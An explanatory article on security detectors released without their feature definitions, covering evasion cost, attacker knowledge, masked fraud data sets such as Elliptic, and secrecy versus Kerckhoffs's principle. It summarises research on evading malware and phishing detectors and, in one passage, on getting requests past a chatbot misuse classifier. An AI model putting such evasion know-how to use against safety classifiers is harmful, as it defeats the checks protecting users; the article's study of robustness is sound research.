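# Security models published without their feature definitions: confidentiality, reproducibility and outside tests of adversarial robustness

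## Features, evasion and adversarial robustness

Much of the software that protects computers and payment systems uses machine learning. A program learns from labelled examples to tell malicious PDFs from ordinary ones, or phishing pages from real bank sites. The companies and research groups that build these detectors often publish accuracy figures, and sometimes a data set or the trained model, but withhold the exact rules by which the detector measures its inputs, usually because criminals could read them too. Outside researchers then cannot repeat the work, and they struggle to test the detector's adversarial robustness, which is how well it would hold up against someone trying to beat it. Adversarial robustness has a fairly precise definition, which includes the unpublished rules.

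### From bytes to a decision

A learned model works on numbers, so a program called the feature extractor must first turn the file into numbers. Each number is the value of a feature, a measured property of the file such as how many fonts a PDF contains. A feature definition is the exact rule for computing that number from the file. The extractor applies all the rules and outputs a feature vector, which is a list of the numbers in a fixed order.

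Smutz and Stavrou (2012), in *Malicious PDF Detection Using Metadata and Structural Features*, describe a malicious PDF of about 4 MB that an attacker emailed to a chosen target. A font object for Helvetica appears about a thousand bytes into the file, and JavaScript that exploits a flaw in the PDF reader follows a few hundred bytes later. Nearly all the rest is one long stream labelled as compressed data. The stream consists mostly of two encrypted payloads: a Windows program that gives the attacker remote access to the machine, and a harmless PDF to show the victim.

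PDFrate, Smutz and Stavrou's detector, classifies a PDF without opening it or running its scripts. Its extractor reads the file's bytes and records features such as the number of characters in the title and author fields, or the size of the images. These features go to a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each cast a vote, and the score is the percentage of votes for "malicious". One PDF that contained an exploit among ordinary document elements scored 84.4 per cent. The detector's operator sets the threshold for flagging a file, and PDFrate would flag this one at a threshold of 50 per cent but not at 90 per cent. Smutz and Stavrou compared it with a 2 KB PDF that contained the same exploit and almost nothing else, which scored 100 per cent. Two files prove little, but the one with ordinary document elements scored lower, and an attacker can add such elements.

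The detector flags a file z when s(φ(z)) ≥ τ, where φ is the extractor, s is the scoring model and τ is the threshold. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) use the same composition for the whole field in *SoK*, their survey of attacks on malware detectors and defences against them. They also note that malware detection has no standard feature definitions, so each designer defines their own φ.

A feature's name, definition, value, weight and importance are easily confused, but a publisher can release any one of them without the rest. A name such as "font count" does not fully specify how the feature is calculated. The Helvetica object above reads, in part, "/Type/Font/Subtype/Type1/BaseFont/Helvetica". A rule that counts the string "/Font" finds one font there, while a rule that counts "Font" finds two, because "BaseFont" also contains that string. In the small PDF, 70 per cent of the file sits in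 an object labelled as the "Creator" metadata item, which metadata extraction tools do not report. "Length of the creator field" could therefore be zero or more than a thousand bytes, depending on the extractor.

A feature's value is the number that its defining rule yields for one file, while its weight is part of the model and is the same for every file. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) shows both in Drebin, an Android malware detector. Each Drebin feature is a string, such as the permission to send text messages, and its value is 1 if the string occurs in the app and 0 if it does not. The model multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and classifies the app as malware if the total is zero or more. A feature's importance summarizes how much it affects decisions across a collection of files, so a permission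 with a very large weight may rank low if hardly any apps request it. A paper may therefore rank features by name without defining them, and a model file may reveal weights identified only by their positions in a vector.

### Evasion

Evasion means changing a malicious object so that a trained detector classifies it as harmless, without losing its malicious function. Preserving that function is the hard part. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, call an attack realizable only if the attacker transforms the file itself, the detector then mislabels it, and the malicious function survives. EvadeML, the main attack program in their experiments, inserts, deletes and swaps PDF objects at random, and tests each variant both in a sandbox (an isolated test machine) and against the detector.

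Ordinary accuracy tests do not measure resistance to evasion. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017, first published in 2014) explain that such tests assume the data a detector meets in service follow the same distribution as the data its designers collected, an assumption that an adaptive adversary deliberately breaks. The gap between accuracy and robustness can be large. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) attacked Drebin, then among the best detectors of its kind, by transplanting pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones. Their program took a few minutes on average to produce each evasive app.

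### Robustness as the attacker's least cost

A natural way to measure a classifier's robustness is to find how far an attacker must depart from their ideal input to evade it. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, defined the minimal adversarial cost as the smallest weighted distance between that ideal input and any input the classifier labels harmless. For a spammer, the ideal input is the best sales pitch, and deleting the product's name from it adds more to the distance than deleting most other words. Later work, such as *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), kept both the definition and the separate weight for each feature.

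Lowd and Meek minimised the attacker's cost over all feature vectors, including those that no real message could produce. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, restrict the search to examples the attacker can produce. They draw a graph in which each node is one of these examples and each edge is a single change with a cost. The minimum cost of evasion is then the cost of the lowest-cost path from the original example to any node that the detector passes. Their toy Twitter-bot detector uses only an account's age in days and the number of replies to its tweets, and each edge adds or removes one day or one reply.

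Written over real objects, the definition becomes:

R(z) = min C(z, z′), over all z′ in F(z) for which s(φ(z′)) < τ

z is the original malicious object, and F(z) is the set of real objects that the attacker can make from z and that still do what z does. C(z, z′) measures the money, effort or lost effect involved in changing z to z′. If nothing in F(z) gets past the detector, R(z) is infinite. Averaging R(z) over many malicious objects gives a single score for the detector. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) uses a feature-space version of this average, called "hardness of evasion". When features are binary and each change counts as one, it is the average minimum number of features that an attacker has to flip.

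Besides the model and the threshold, the formula contains the extractor φ, the feasible set F and the cost function C. An example with invented numbers shows how φ affects the changes an attacker must make, even when the weights, the threshold and the name of the feature stay the same. Suppose a detector gives a PDF three points for a script, subtracts half a point per font, and flags the file at one point or more. The malicious file has one script, which the attacker needs, and the single Helvetica object. If φ counts "/Font", the score is 2.5 and the attacker must add four such font objects to get below one. If φ counts "Font", each object counts twice, so the score starts at 2 and two more objects are enough. If φ counts strings anywhere in the file without parsing it, the attacker can type the word a few times in a comment instead of adding fonts.

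Lowd and Meek write that when the mapping from objects to features is hard to determine, an attacker may be unable to construct chosen inputs or even define a cost over them. They then assume that the attacker knows the mapping. An outside evaluator without the feature definitions faces the same obstacle and cannot make that assumption.

Even with full access to a model and its feature definitions, few people compute the exact minimum effort needed to evade it. A successful attack gives only an upper bound, because an easier attack may exist. A claim of robustness needs a lower bound, which requires a proof or an exhaustive search, not just a failed attack. Kulynych and colleagues, however, used graph search to find provable minima for an attacker who knows the model's parameters and feature mapping.

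### Feature space and problem space

Researchers often assume, for simplicity, that the attacker can edit the feature vector directly. These vectors make up the feature space, while the real files, pages or payments make up the problem space. Tong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a PDF detector whose features include the file's size and whether a certain harmless object is present. In feature space, an attacker can change the object's value from 0 to 1 and lower the size at the same time. But adding the object to a real PDF makes the file larger, so the attacker can produce a PDF that matches the vector only by also removing other content.

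Pierazzi and colleagues describe this relation in general terms. For software, the extractor usually has no inverse, because a given vector may match many programs or none. The attacker therefore has to change the real object and extract its features again. The resulting vector is x + δ + η, where x is the original vector, δ is the change the attacker wanted, and η is any further change caused by keeping the object valid. They call η the side-effect features. The extra bytes in the PDF example are a mild case. Side effects may help or hinder the attacker, and computing them in advance is generally infeasible for software. A real attack also has to satisfy constraints that a list of numbers cannot fully express: the attacker must have the means to make the change, the program must keep its function and look plausible to a human analyst, and the change must survive routine clean-up such as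 the removal of dead code.

From this they prove that a working evasive object can exist only if the feature-space problem has a solution under constraints that reflect what real objects allow. A defender who could show that no permissible feature vector evades detection would therefore have shown that no permissible file does. The converse does not hold in general, because a vector that evades detection may not correspond to any file that someone can build. It does hold if the attacker also knows transformations that set the features to any permitted values, as with the pixels of an image.

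Modelling attacks in feature space seems to be more misleading for some features than for others. Tong and colleagues hardened several PDF detectors by retraining them on feature-space attacks, then tested them against EvadeML. Detectors based on the document's internal structure were still inadequately protected, while those based on its metadata and content withstood it.

### What the attacker knows

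The formula gives the least cost to an attacker who can find the cheapest route. How near a real attacker comes to it depends on knowledge. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013, set out what that knowledge may include:

- the training data, or part of them;
- the feature representation, meaning how real objects map into feature space;
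- the type of learning algorithm and the form of its decision function;
- the trained model itself, for example its weights;
- feedback from the detector, such as the labels it gives to inputs that the attacker submits.

Papers differ in how they describe an attacker's knowledge of features. In the article on security evaluation, Biggio and colleagues list only "the feature set". *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) also specifies the mapping from e-mails or network packets to features, and allows for partial knowledge of it. An attacker can know the names of the features without knowing the mapping. Li and colleagues grade knowledge of the feature set from 0 to 1, but a single number cannot distinguish someone who has every name and no definitions from someone who has half the definitions.

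The 2013 paper compares two attackers on PDF malware, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. The features were counts of about a hundred PDF keywords. Removing an embedded object tends to corrupt a PDF, whereas adding one is easy, so the experimenters let the counts rise but never fall. They also reversed the minimisation, fixing a budget of added keywords and lowering the score as far as possible within it. With the threshold set so that 0.5 per cent of harmless files raised a false alarm, the attacker with perfect knowledge almost always evaded a linear model by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The attacker used a crude method, raising the count with the most favourable weight, usually that of the keyword "/Linearized", until it hit a cap, then moving to the next.

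The other attacker, with what the paper calls limited knowledge, had neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker collected 100 files, labelled them by querying the detector, trained a surrogate model (an imitation of the target) on them, and planned the attack on the surrogate. The success rate was only slightly lower. That is striking for so small a sample, although the features made the last step unusually simple, because anyone who knows that a feature is a keyword count knows exactly what to insert.

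Both attackers knew the feature definitions. In this experiment, "limited knowledge" meant only that the attacker lacked the data and the weights. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* notes that researchers often assume the adversary knows at least the learning algorithm and the feature representation. That assumption is prudent for testing a defence, but the resulting robustness figure does not show how much harder the attack would have been without the definitions. To measure that difference, researchers needed a working detector with some undocumented features, and they had one in PDFrate.

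## What is withheld, in what form, and what it costs reproducibility

Some publishers release more about their detectors than PDFrate's designers did, and others far less. What they release determines which of three tasks an outsider can do. The first is to rerun the analysis by feeding the published feature vectors to the same learning algorithm and checking that the accuracy matches. The second is to rebuild the detector from raw files or payments, which means writing a new extractor. The third is to test the detector on new data, such as malware that appeared after the paper did. Researchers call all three "reproducibility", but rerunning requires only the vectors, while rebuilding and testing require turning new objects into vectors exactly as the original extractor did.

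### From open code to bare results

The most open publishers release the code that computes their features. Anyone can run the code of FANCI, a detector of domain names generated by malware, and get the same 45 numbers for a given name. Even so, the code can differ from the written definitions. Holmes, Drichel and Meyer (2021) point out in *Sharing FANCI Features* that one feature in the code looks only for IPv4 addresses, although the paper that introduced FANCI defines it to include IPv6 addresses too. Some publishers also release their data. *Bitcoin Research with a Transaction Graph Dataset* (2024) came with all its data and source code, for a graph of 252 million nodes covering 670 million transactions. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, name all nine raw signals behind their detector of covert AI training, which are readings from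 a graphics processor, such as power draw and temperature, taken once a second.

A publisher can also describe every feature in words but withhold the formulas. Elmougy and Liu did this in 2023 with Elliptic++, a data set of Bitcoin addresses, some of them labelled licit or illicit, with 55 features each. Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026), in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, later worked out the formulas from the public ledger and showed that a description can suggest the wrong one. The wording for a feature called the fee share suggests dividing all of an address's fees by all the bitcoin it moved. The released values instead come from splitting the fee of each transaction in proportion to the address's stake in it, then summarising those amounts over all the address's transactions. Suppose an address contributes 2 of the 10 bitcoin in its only transaction, which carries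 a fee of 0.01. The first calculation gives 0.005 and the second 0.002. Across the whole data set, Liang and colleagues found that the first calculation came within one per cent of the released value for 7.65 per cent of addresses, and the second for 99.99 per cent.

A partial feature list, such as PDFrate's, discloses less than a full one, and a list of categories discloses less still. Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, gave only categories when they released the original Elliptic data set, named after the blockchain intelligence company that supplied it. Each of its 203,769 transactions has 166 features, which the paper divides into 94 "local" features, with examples such as the transaction fee, and 72 that summarise neighbouring transactions. Google has shipped Chrome's phishing filter with the feature names replaced by hashes, which are fixed-length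 codes computed from the names.

Other owners publish feature values without saying what the features mean, or publish no values and let outsiders submit objects for scoring. The least open publish only results. *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity* (Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues, 2026) mentions RMGANets, a Bitcoin classifier whose developers reported state-of-the-art results in 2024 but released neither the data nor the code behind them.

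The table shows what an outsider can do with each form alone. Owners often combine forms. For example, Elliptic's users received both categories and masked columns.

| What outsiders get | Rerun the analysis | Rebuild the detector | Test it on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor code, data and model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full list in words, with feature values | Yes | Roughly, until someone recovers the exact rules | Only with a rebuilt extractor |
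| Partial list | No | In part | No |
| Categories only | No | No | No |
| Model with hashed feature names | No | No | Only if the extractor comes with it |
| Masked columns | Yes | No | No |
| Query access | No | No, only imitate it | Yes |
| Results alone | No | No | No |

The order is only approximate, because masked columns let a researcher repeat every calculation in a paper but not score new payments, while query access lets the researcher score new payments but not check any of the paper's figures.

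### Three ways to mask a column

Owners of fraud data tend to release masked columns, and how hard the mask is to undo depends on the transformation used. Elliptic standardised its features, replacing each value x with (x − μ)/σ, where μ is the column's mean and σ its standard deviation. This shifts and rescales a column but preserves the order and relative spacing of its values, so anyone who can work out μ and σ for a column can recover the original values.

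A widely available data set of card payments hides its features more thoroughly. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) compiled it from two days of European transactions in September 2013. It contains 284,807 transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. The accompanying note on OpenML, a public repository of data sets, states that "due to confidentiality issues, we cannot provide the original features". Users instead get columns V1 to V28, which are principal components. Each is a weighted sum of the original columns, with weights chosen so that the first component captures as much of the variation in the data as possible and each later one captures as much as possible of the remainder. Only the time and amount of each payment were not transformed. Even a researcher who learned all the original feature definitions could not compute V1 for a new payment without the table of weights.

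Elliptic's later data set, Elliptic2, covers 49 million groups of Bitcoin addresses and 196 million links between them. Bellei, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The Shape of Money Laundering*, explain that "to protect the intellectual property of Elliptic, most features were categorized into bins". A bin replaces an exact number with the range it falls in, so nobody can recover the number from the bin alone. The binning did not affect the paper's own experiments, because Bellei and colleagues trained their models only on the shape of the graph. They left out the node and link features because the full data did not fit in the memory of a graphics processor.

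### How outsiders unmasked Elliptic

Standardisation did little to conceal data taken from a public ledger. A user of Kaggle, a site for sharing data sets, identified the columns for volume, fee and the numbers of inputs, outputs and unique addresses. The user then matched about 99.5 per cent of Elliptic's anonymous entries to real Bitcoin transactions, using these columns, the collection dates and the shape of the graph.

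Šafář and colleagues started from that match. Every column except the time step had a mean of zero and a variance of one, which suggested standardisation. In a column of counts, the smallest gap between masked values probably represents a difference of one. If a count of inputs rises in steps of 0.2, for example, the original standard deviation would be 5. The team guessed that some columns, with values bunched at two extremes and a midpoint, were correlations, and rescaled them to run from −1 to 1. They then sorted the transactions into groups with low, middle and high values, looked them up in the ledger, and searched for a property shared within each group but different between groups.

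To check their guesses, they recomputed the features from the ledger and standardised them as Elliptic had. They had identified 91 of the 94 local features and 60 of the other 72, and all of these matched exactly. They also identified the transactions that the Kaggle map had missed.

Weber and colleagues wrote in the original paper's abstract that some features drew on non-public data, but in the body that all of them used only public information. Outsiders can now compute 151 of the 166 features from the public ledger, which mostly resolves the contradiction. The other 15 could still draw on either public or non-public data.

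### What the masks had hidden

Only 21 of Elliptic's 94 "local" features describe the transaction itself. The rest summarise the histories of the Bitcoin addresses involved, such as how much each had received in total. Šafář and colleagues found that Elliptic had computed these histories once, up to block 575,059 of the ledger. That is about 87,000 blocks after the last transaction in the data set, according to the block numbers that Liang and colleagues give. The features of a 2016 transaction therefore include what its addresses did in later years, which a detector running at the time could not have known.

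This is a case of data leakage, in which a model's training or test data include information that would be unavailable in real use, inflating its score. The address histories cause another leak. They are identical for every transaction involving the same address, and Elliptic labels a transaction according to who controls the addresses that fund it. A model can therefore classify a test transaction correctly by recognising an address from its training data. Šafář and colleagues show that the leaks exist but do not measure how much they raised published scores.

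Many papers may be affected. Liang and colleagues counted 1,154 citations of the Elliptic paper on Google Scholar in October 2026, and the masked features misled some of the researchers who tried to improve on it. Elmougy and Liu added address features to Elliptic's transactions because they believed the original columns had none. Two later re-evaluations, by Maganti and by Khaleghpour and McKinney, tightened the separation between training and test data but kept the original columns, so the leak remained, as Liang and colleagues point out. These researchers had all the feature values and could rerun any experiment, but they could not see that a column labelled "local" contained information from the future.

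Masking the features also stopped investigators from using the models, because without definitions nobody could compute the inputs for a new transaction. Elliptic's newest data date from October 2017, before Bitcoin adopted a transaction format called Taproot, so researchers could not check whether a model trained on Elliptic would work on Taproot transactions.

Liang and colleagues measured the effect of leakage in Elliptic++. Their recomputed features matched the released values for at least 99.9 per cent of the 265,352 labelled addresses they used. They trained a random forest and scored it by F1 on illicit addresses, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of illicit addresses caught, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the original split into training and test data, which ignores time, the forest scored 0.846. When they trained it on earlier addresses and tested it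 on later ones, it scored 0.257. When they also recomputed the features so that none used information from after the cut-off, it scored 0.291, about the same as a simple logistic regression at 0.285.

Nearly all of the fall comes from dividing the data by time, which anyone could have done without the feature definitions, because Elmougy and Liu released the time step of each address. The recovered definitions made it possible to check whether the features leaked too. They did, but for only 1.45 per cent of training addresses, and removing that leak changed the forest's score by about as much as rerunning it with a different random seed. In Elliptic++, then, secrecy kept people from ruling out the features as a second cause of the inflated result, but it did not cause that result. Secrecy mattered more in the original Elliptic data, because Weber and colleagues had already divided the transactions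 by time and the leak was in the features, where outsiders could not see it. Both studies concern one family of Bitcoin data, so they show how the damage can happen but not how common it is.

### Four reasons for withholding

The card-payment data came from a collaboration between the payments company Worldline and a research group at the Université Libre de Bruxelles. "Confidentiality issues" could mean that fraudsters might learn to avoid detection, that competitors might copy Worldline's methods, that someone might identify the cardholders, or that a contract forbade release. Owners often don't say which. Only the first is a security argument, and it depends on the claim that publishing the definitions would make the detector less effective. The other reasons could justify secrecy even if criminals gained nothing from the definitions.

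Li and colleagues conclude from their survey of malware detection that knowing the defender's features is critical to an attacker's success, which gives some support to the security argument for withholding them. By contrast, Rahman and Tajdari invite others to attack their classifier, saying that published attacks will help them strengthen it.

Bellei and colleagues cite trade secrecy as the reason for the bins in Elliptic2 and do not mention evasion in their explanation. They also withheld some of the company's labels, again citing intellectual property. A competitor could certainly use a list of which addresses belong to which criminals, but that list is not a feature definition. Trade secrecy still allows private disclosure, since a company can show its definitions to a tester who signs a confidentiality agreement and does not sell a rival product.

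Privacy is mainly a reason to protect records. A feature definition such as "amount spent in the past 24 hours" doesn't reveal what any particular person spent, so an owner worried only about cardholders could publish the definitions and withhold the records. FANCI works roughly this way, with a public feature extractor and private domain names. Elliptic published its records but not its feature definitions.

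Contracts and licences can remain in force after the information they protect becomes public. Elliptic's licence forbids distributing modified versions of the data, so Šafář and colleagues could not publish a corrected copy of the data set, even though they had worked out what was wrong with it and how to fix it. They decided that the ban also covered their list of identified transactions. Instead, they released a tool that builds a new data set from the old labels, which each user has to run privately.

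### When shared values give away the inputs

Holmes and colleagues used FANCI to test whether sharing feature values protects privacy better than sharing the raw objects. Some malware contacts its operator by generating thousands of random-looking domain names and trying each one until it finds one the operator has registered. Most of the names do not exist, so FANCI looks for them among a network's failed lookups. The harmless failures come from typing errors and badly configured software, and they can reveal which sites people visit or which programs they run. Organizations that want to pool examples for training would rather not share those names.

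A feature vector reveals some exact facts about a domain name, although the number of names that could match it makes it look safe. Holmes and colleagues estimate that there are about 10^402 possible domain names and 10^65 possible vectors, so an average vector fits some 10^337 names. But one feature is the number of different characters in a name, and another is that number divided by the name's length, leaving out dots and the ending (such as ".com"). If these are 8 and 0.8, the name has ten characters. If the share of digits is 0.3, three of the ten are digits.

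Real names are far less varied than random strings, so the researchers also trained a neural network to turn vectors back into names. They used failed lookups from two universities and an association of Czech universities, about 362,000 names from each. They measured the error in each guess as the number of single-character edits needed to turn it into the true name, divided by the length of the longer of the two. The average was about 0.5 for names from the data the network had trained on, and between 0.61 and 0.75 for names from a different institution, which is the realistic case. The best tenth of the guesses for a different institution averaged 0.276, but around half of these were reverse lookups, which follow a fixed pattern based on an IP address, and many of the rest concerned spam filtering. Holmes and colleagues do not consider such names sensitive and judge the overall risk of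 sharing to be low.

That is reasonable for an attacker who has to reconstruct names from scratch. An attacker with a list of suspected names could instead run the public extractor on each one and look for matching vectors, a simpler method that the experiment did not try. A match would not prove that a suspected name was in the collection, because different names can produce the same vector. The three collections had no names in common, yet any two of them shared thousands of vectors.

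Matching worked almost perfectly on the Elliptic data because the Bitcoin ledger is a complete public list of candidate transactions. How much outsiders can learn from the published values therefore depends on what other data they have. There is no public ledger of card payments, but a bank or large shop with its own records from the two days in 2013 that the card data covers could in principle use the unmasked times and amounts to look for its customers.

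### Detectors with no feature list

Unlike the detectors discussed so far, a neural network that reads raw text has no list of features that someone could publish. Holmes and colleagues call such models "feature-less", in contrast to FANCI, because they learn what to extract from a domain name. Li and colleagues instead allow the extractor φ to be designed by hand, learned, or a mixture of the two. Their version is more useful here because the formula from the previous section still applies. The network's early layers act as φ, and its weights are the feature definitions. These definitions are exact and a computer can run them, but a person cannot read them as a list.

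A classifier might screen requests to a chatbot for misuse, such as asking it to write a phishing email. An outsider who has the weights can score any request without knowing what the layers measure, provided the owner also explains how to prepare the input, including whether the classifier receives one message or the whole conversation and how the text is split into units. Those rules are closest to ordinary feature definitions. The training data determine what the layers learn, so rebuilding the classifier requires them, along with the network design and the training procedure.

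The owner will probably also have a written policy on which requests count as misuse. This policy is a rule for labelling requests, not a list of features. In the formula for the attacker's least cost, it helps define F(z), the set of reworded requests that still ask for the forbidden thing. Without the policy, a tester who gets a request past the classifier cannot tell whether they evaded the classifier or asked for something the owner permits. Labels can be opaque in ordinary detectors too. Elliptic never released the records that link its transactions to real companies and criminals, so outsiders still cannot check its labels, even though they now understand 151 of its features.

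The threshold matters too, as it did with PDFrate. A regulator using Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to look for secret training might set a low threshold and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would set a higher one to avoid bothering customers. The weights would be the same, but the detector with the higher threshold would be easier to evade.

A misuse policy published alone would allow less reproduction than the verbal feature list in Elliptic++ did. Liang and colleagues could test readings of "fee share" against the released values until one matched. A misuse policy comes with no such values, so two teams could follow it faithfully, train separate networks on their own examples, and end up with classifiers that miss different requests.

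## The argument for keeping features secret, premise by premise

The security argument for withholding feature definitions has four premises:

1. An attacker who knows the features can evade the detector at lower cost.
2. Publication is an important way for attackers to learn them.
3. Once attackers know the features, the defender cannot replace them cheaply.
4. The protection is worth more than the outside scrutiny that secrecy prevents.

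The argument needs all four, and each may be true of one detector and false of another.

Secrecy can raise the cost of finding the cheapest way to evade a detector, but it cannot raise R(z), the attacker's least cost of evasion. Publishing the feature list doesn't change the extractor, the model, the threshold or the set of feasible changes, so R(z) stays the same. The value of secrecy against any one attacker is therefore at most the cost of the cheapest other way to find that evasion. If a criminal can pay someone 5,000 dollars to work out what a detector measures, secrecy adds at most 5,000 dollars to that criminal's costs, or 500 dollars each if ten criminals share the payment equally.

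### Knowledge and the cost of evasion

The invented PDF detector shows why knowing the features should help an attacker. An attacker who knows its exact rule for counting fonts can change the count by typing a word into a comment. One who knows only the name "font count" will probably add real font objects, which is more work, and one who knows neither may spend days editing the title and images to no effect.

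However, many attacks, such as EvadeML's, succeed without any knowledge of the features. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) call probing attacks commonplace because the attacker only needs to submit samples and see the responses, as any customer can. Their simulated attacker starts from one sample, searches outwards for others that the detector accepts, and then blends the accepted samples to produce as many new ones as needed.

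That simulation is weaker evidence against secrecy than it appears. The simulated attacker works in feature space, whereas a criminal without the definitions can only edit a web page and hope that the edit changes something the detector measures. EvadeML works on real files, so it avoids this problem, but it needs many attempts, which a defender may notice or limit. A weaker form of the premise therefore holds. Knowing the features helps the attacker, and it helps more when the detector is hard to query. Researchers have measured this advantage on PDFrate.

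### Publication and the other ways to learn

The best argument for treating publication as a separate danger is that it gives everyone an exact definition at once and for free, including criminals who could never reverse-engineer a program. Knowledge from probing or gossip tends to be partial and may be out of date.

But this kind of secret can get out in several other ways. When Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues introduced the theory of strategic classification in 2016, they warned that secrecy "is not a robust solution", since information may leak and outsiders can often learn a classifier from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) quotes the warning and adds the example of a German campaign that asked the public to donate their credit records so that it could reconstruct the secret scoring formula of the credit bureau SCHUFA. Fraudsters could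 not recruit openly as the campaign did, but they would not need thousands of volunteers if they could submit their own test cases.

How much publishing the feature definitions helps attackers depends mostly on where the detector runs. A bank's fraud model runs on the bank's own servers, where few outsiders see its code, and fraudsters learn about it slowly, from the payments it refuses. A paper that defined its features could be their best source of information. If the detector ships inside a product, every copy contains the feature extractor, which an attacker can take apart, as researchers did with Chrome's phishing filter. Withholding the definitions from a paper then protects the detector only from attackers who can't reverse-engineer the product.

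### The cost of new features

A defender can retrain a model overnight, but new features take longer to produce. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example. Suppose harmless samples have the values (1, 1) on two features, malicious ones have (0, 0), and the detector accepts any sample with a 1 on either feature. If an attacker gets through with (1, 0), the defender can recover by retraining the detector to use only the second feature. If the attacker sends (1, 1), retraining can't help, because the malicious sample now matches the harmless ones on both features. The defender has to invent new features and collect new data, which Sethi and Kantardzic describe as tedious work for human experts.

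An attacker with the full feature list knows everything that a sample must imitate, and so is more likely to send (1, 1). The harm a leak would do is a reason to keep the list secret. It also makes depending on secrecy risky, because a defender who cannot readily replace a secret has no good response when it gets out. Cryptographers faced this problem in the nineteenth century.

### Kerckhoffs, Shannon and the missing key

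Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), listed six requirements for an army's cipher. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. By "secret" he means the material part of the system, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines, not the key. He argues that even if no clerk commits treason, a system in many hands is at risk in every battle that any of its holders fights.

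Claude Shannon made the same assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He assumed that the enemy knows the system and how likely each key is, but not which key is in use. He called this pessimistic and therefore safe, but also realistic in the long run, because users should expect an enemy to find out their system eventually.

Kerckhoffs required that a cipher not depend on the secrecy of its design, but he did not show that hiding the design is useless. An army whose cipher met his requirement could still keep its machines locked up. A defender of secret features can also object that the principle does not carry over to detectors. A cipher's designer can publish the design because the key remains secret, but an ordinary detector has no key, so publishing its features and model leaves nothing hidden. The obvious reply is to call the feature list itself the key. Whether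 it counts as one depends on four properties that make a cryptographic key worth relying on.

A computer picks a 128-bit key at random from about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities, so expertise doesn't help an attacker guess it. Features are easier to guess because designers pick them to distinguish malicious objects from harmless ones, and an attacker with the same expertise will think of many of the same ones. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian (2022), in *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors*, simulated an attacker who guesses that a detector uses the length of a web address, and so shortens the address. Averaged over 13 types of classifier, the share of phishing pages detected fell by 12 per cent on one data set and by 75 per cent on another.

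**Replaceability.** Generating a new key takes a moment, whereas new features can take months of work. Kerckhoffs called even the freedom to change cipher keys a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on during a long, turbulent campaign. A company with old copies of its detector on millions of machines has a similar problem.

The argument assumes that features stay secret while the detector is in use. The key of a good cipher does stay secret, however many messages the enemy collects. But a detector's verdicts depend on its features, so an attacker who changes one thing at a time and watches the score gradually learns what matters.

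**Measurable strength.** The number of keys an attacker would have to try sets an upper limit on a cipher's strength, and the best published attack lowers that limit. Nobody can give a comparable number for a secret feature list, partly because an attacker rarely needs the whole list. Guessing three influential features out of two hundred may be enough.

An ordinary feature list does badly on all four. Its owner might answer that secrecy only needs to delay attackers. But while working out the features may take an attacker weeks, the same research can then be used for every later malicious file. Kerckhoffs made a similar point about ciphers when officers argued that orders in the field need protection for only three or four hours. He replied that once the enemy has broken one message, they can immediately read every later message in the same key.

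### Detectors built around a deliberate secret

Some researchers have tried to give detectors a real key. KIDS, which Mrdović and Draženović presented in 2010, looks for abnormal network traffic by cutting each message into "words" and checking whether the words and their order are typical. The key is the set of byte values at which it cuts. An attacker without the key should not know which words the detector checks, and so should not be able to imitate normal ones. The defender can choose the key at random and replace it by retraining the detector.

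Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues showed in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS* (2015) that an attacker who can submit messages and observe the response can recover the key with few queries. The key is a set of byte values, so there are 2^256 possible keys, but an attacker who can test each byte value separately needs only 256 yes-or-no queries to find the right one. Ciphers avoid this weakness because a nearly correct key is no more useful than any other wrong key.

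Another approach is to randomise the detector's answers. A detector that is 80 per cent sure a sample is harmless might answer "harmless" only 80 per cent of the time, which makes probing less informative. Sethi and colleagues tried this on five data sets. An attacker who trusted every answer did worse than before, with success falling by about 23 per cent on average. An attacker who sent each probe five times and kept only those that the detector passed every time recovered most of that loss, because repetition averages out the randomness.

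Sethi and colleagues therefore proposed hiding which features matter. The defender trains the working detector on half the features and reserves the other half. Attackers cannot discover the reserved features by probing the working detector, because it does not use them. Holding back half the features lowered accuracy from 93.1 to 89.4 per cent on their phishing data, which have 46 features. In the same data, 99 per cent of the attack samples still passed the working detector, but only 47 per cent of them also passed a model trained on the reserved features, so the defender could notice the attack and retrain. In two sets of handwritten digits, the second figure was 32 per cent.

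They argue that the scheme does not violate Kerckhoffs's principle because the working detector does not use the hidden features. This is true of the working detector, which performs equally badly whether or not the reserve is secret, but not of the alarm, which works only while attackers leave the reserved features unchanged. There are about eight trillion ways to choose 23 features out of 46, but an attacker who knows all 46 need not guess which half is in reserve, because imitating harmless pages on every feature defeats any choice. The reserve can also be used only once, because new probes begin to expose it after the defender retrains on it.

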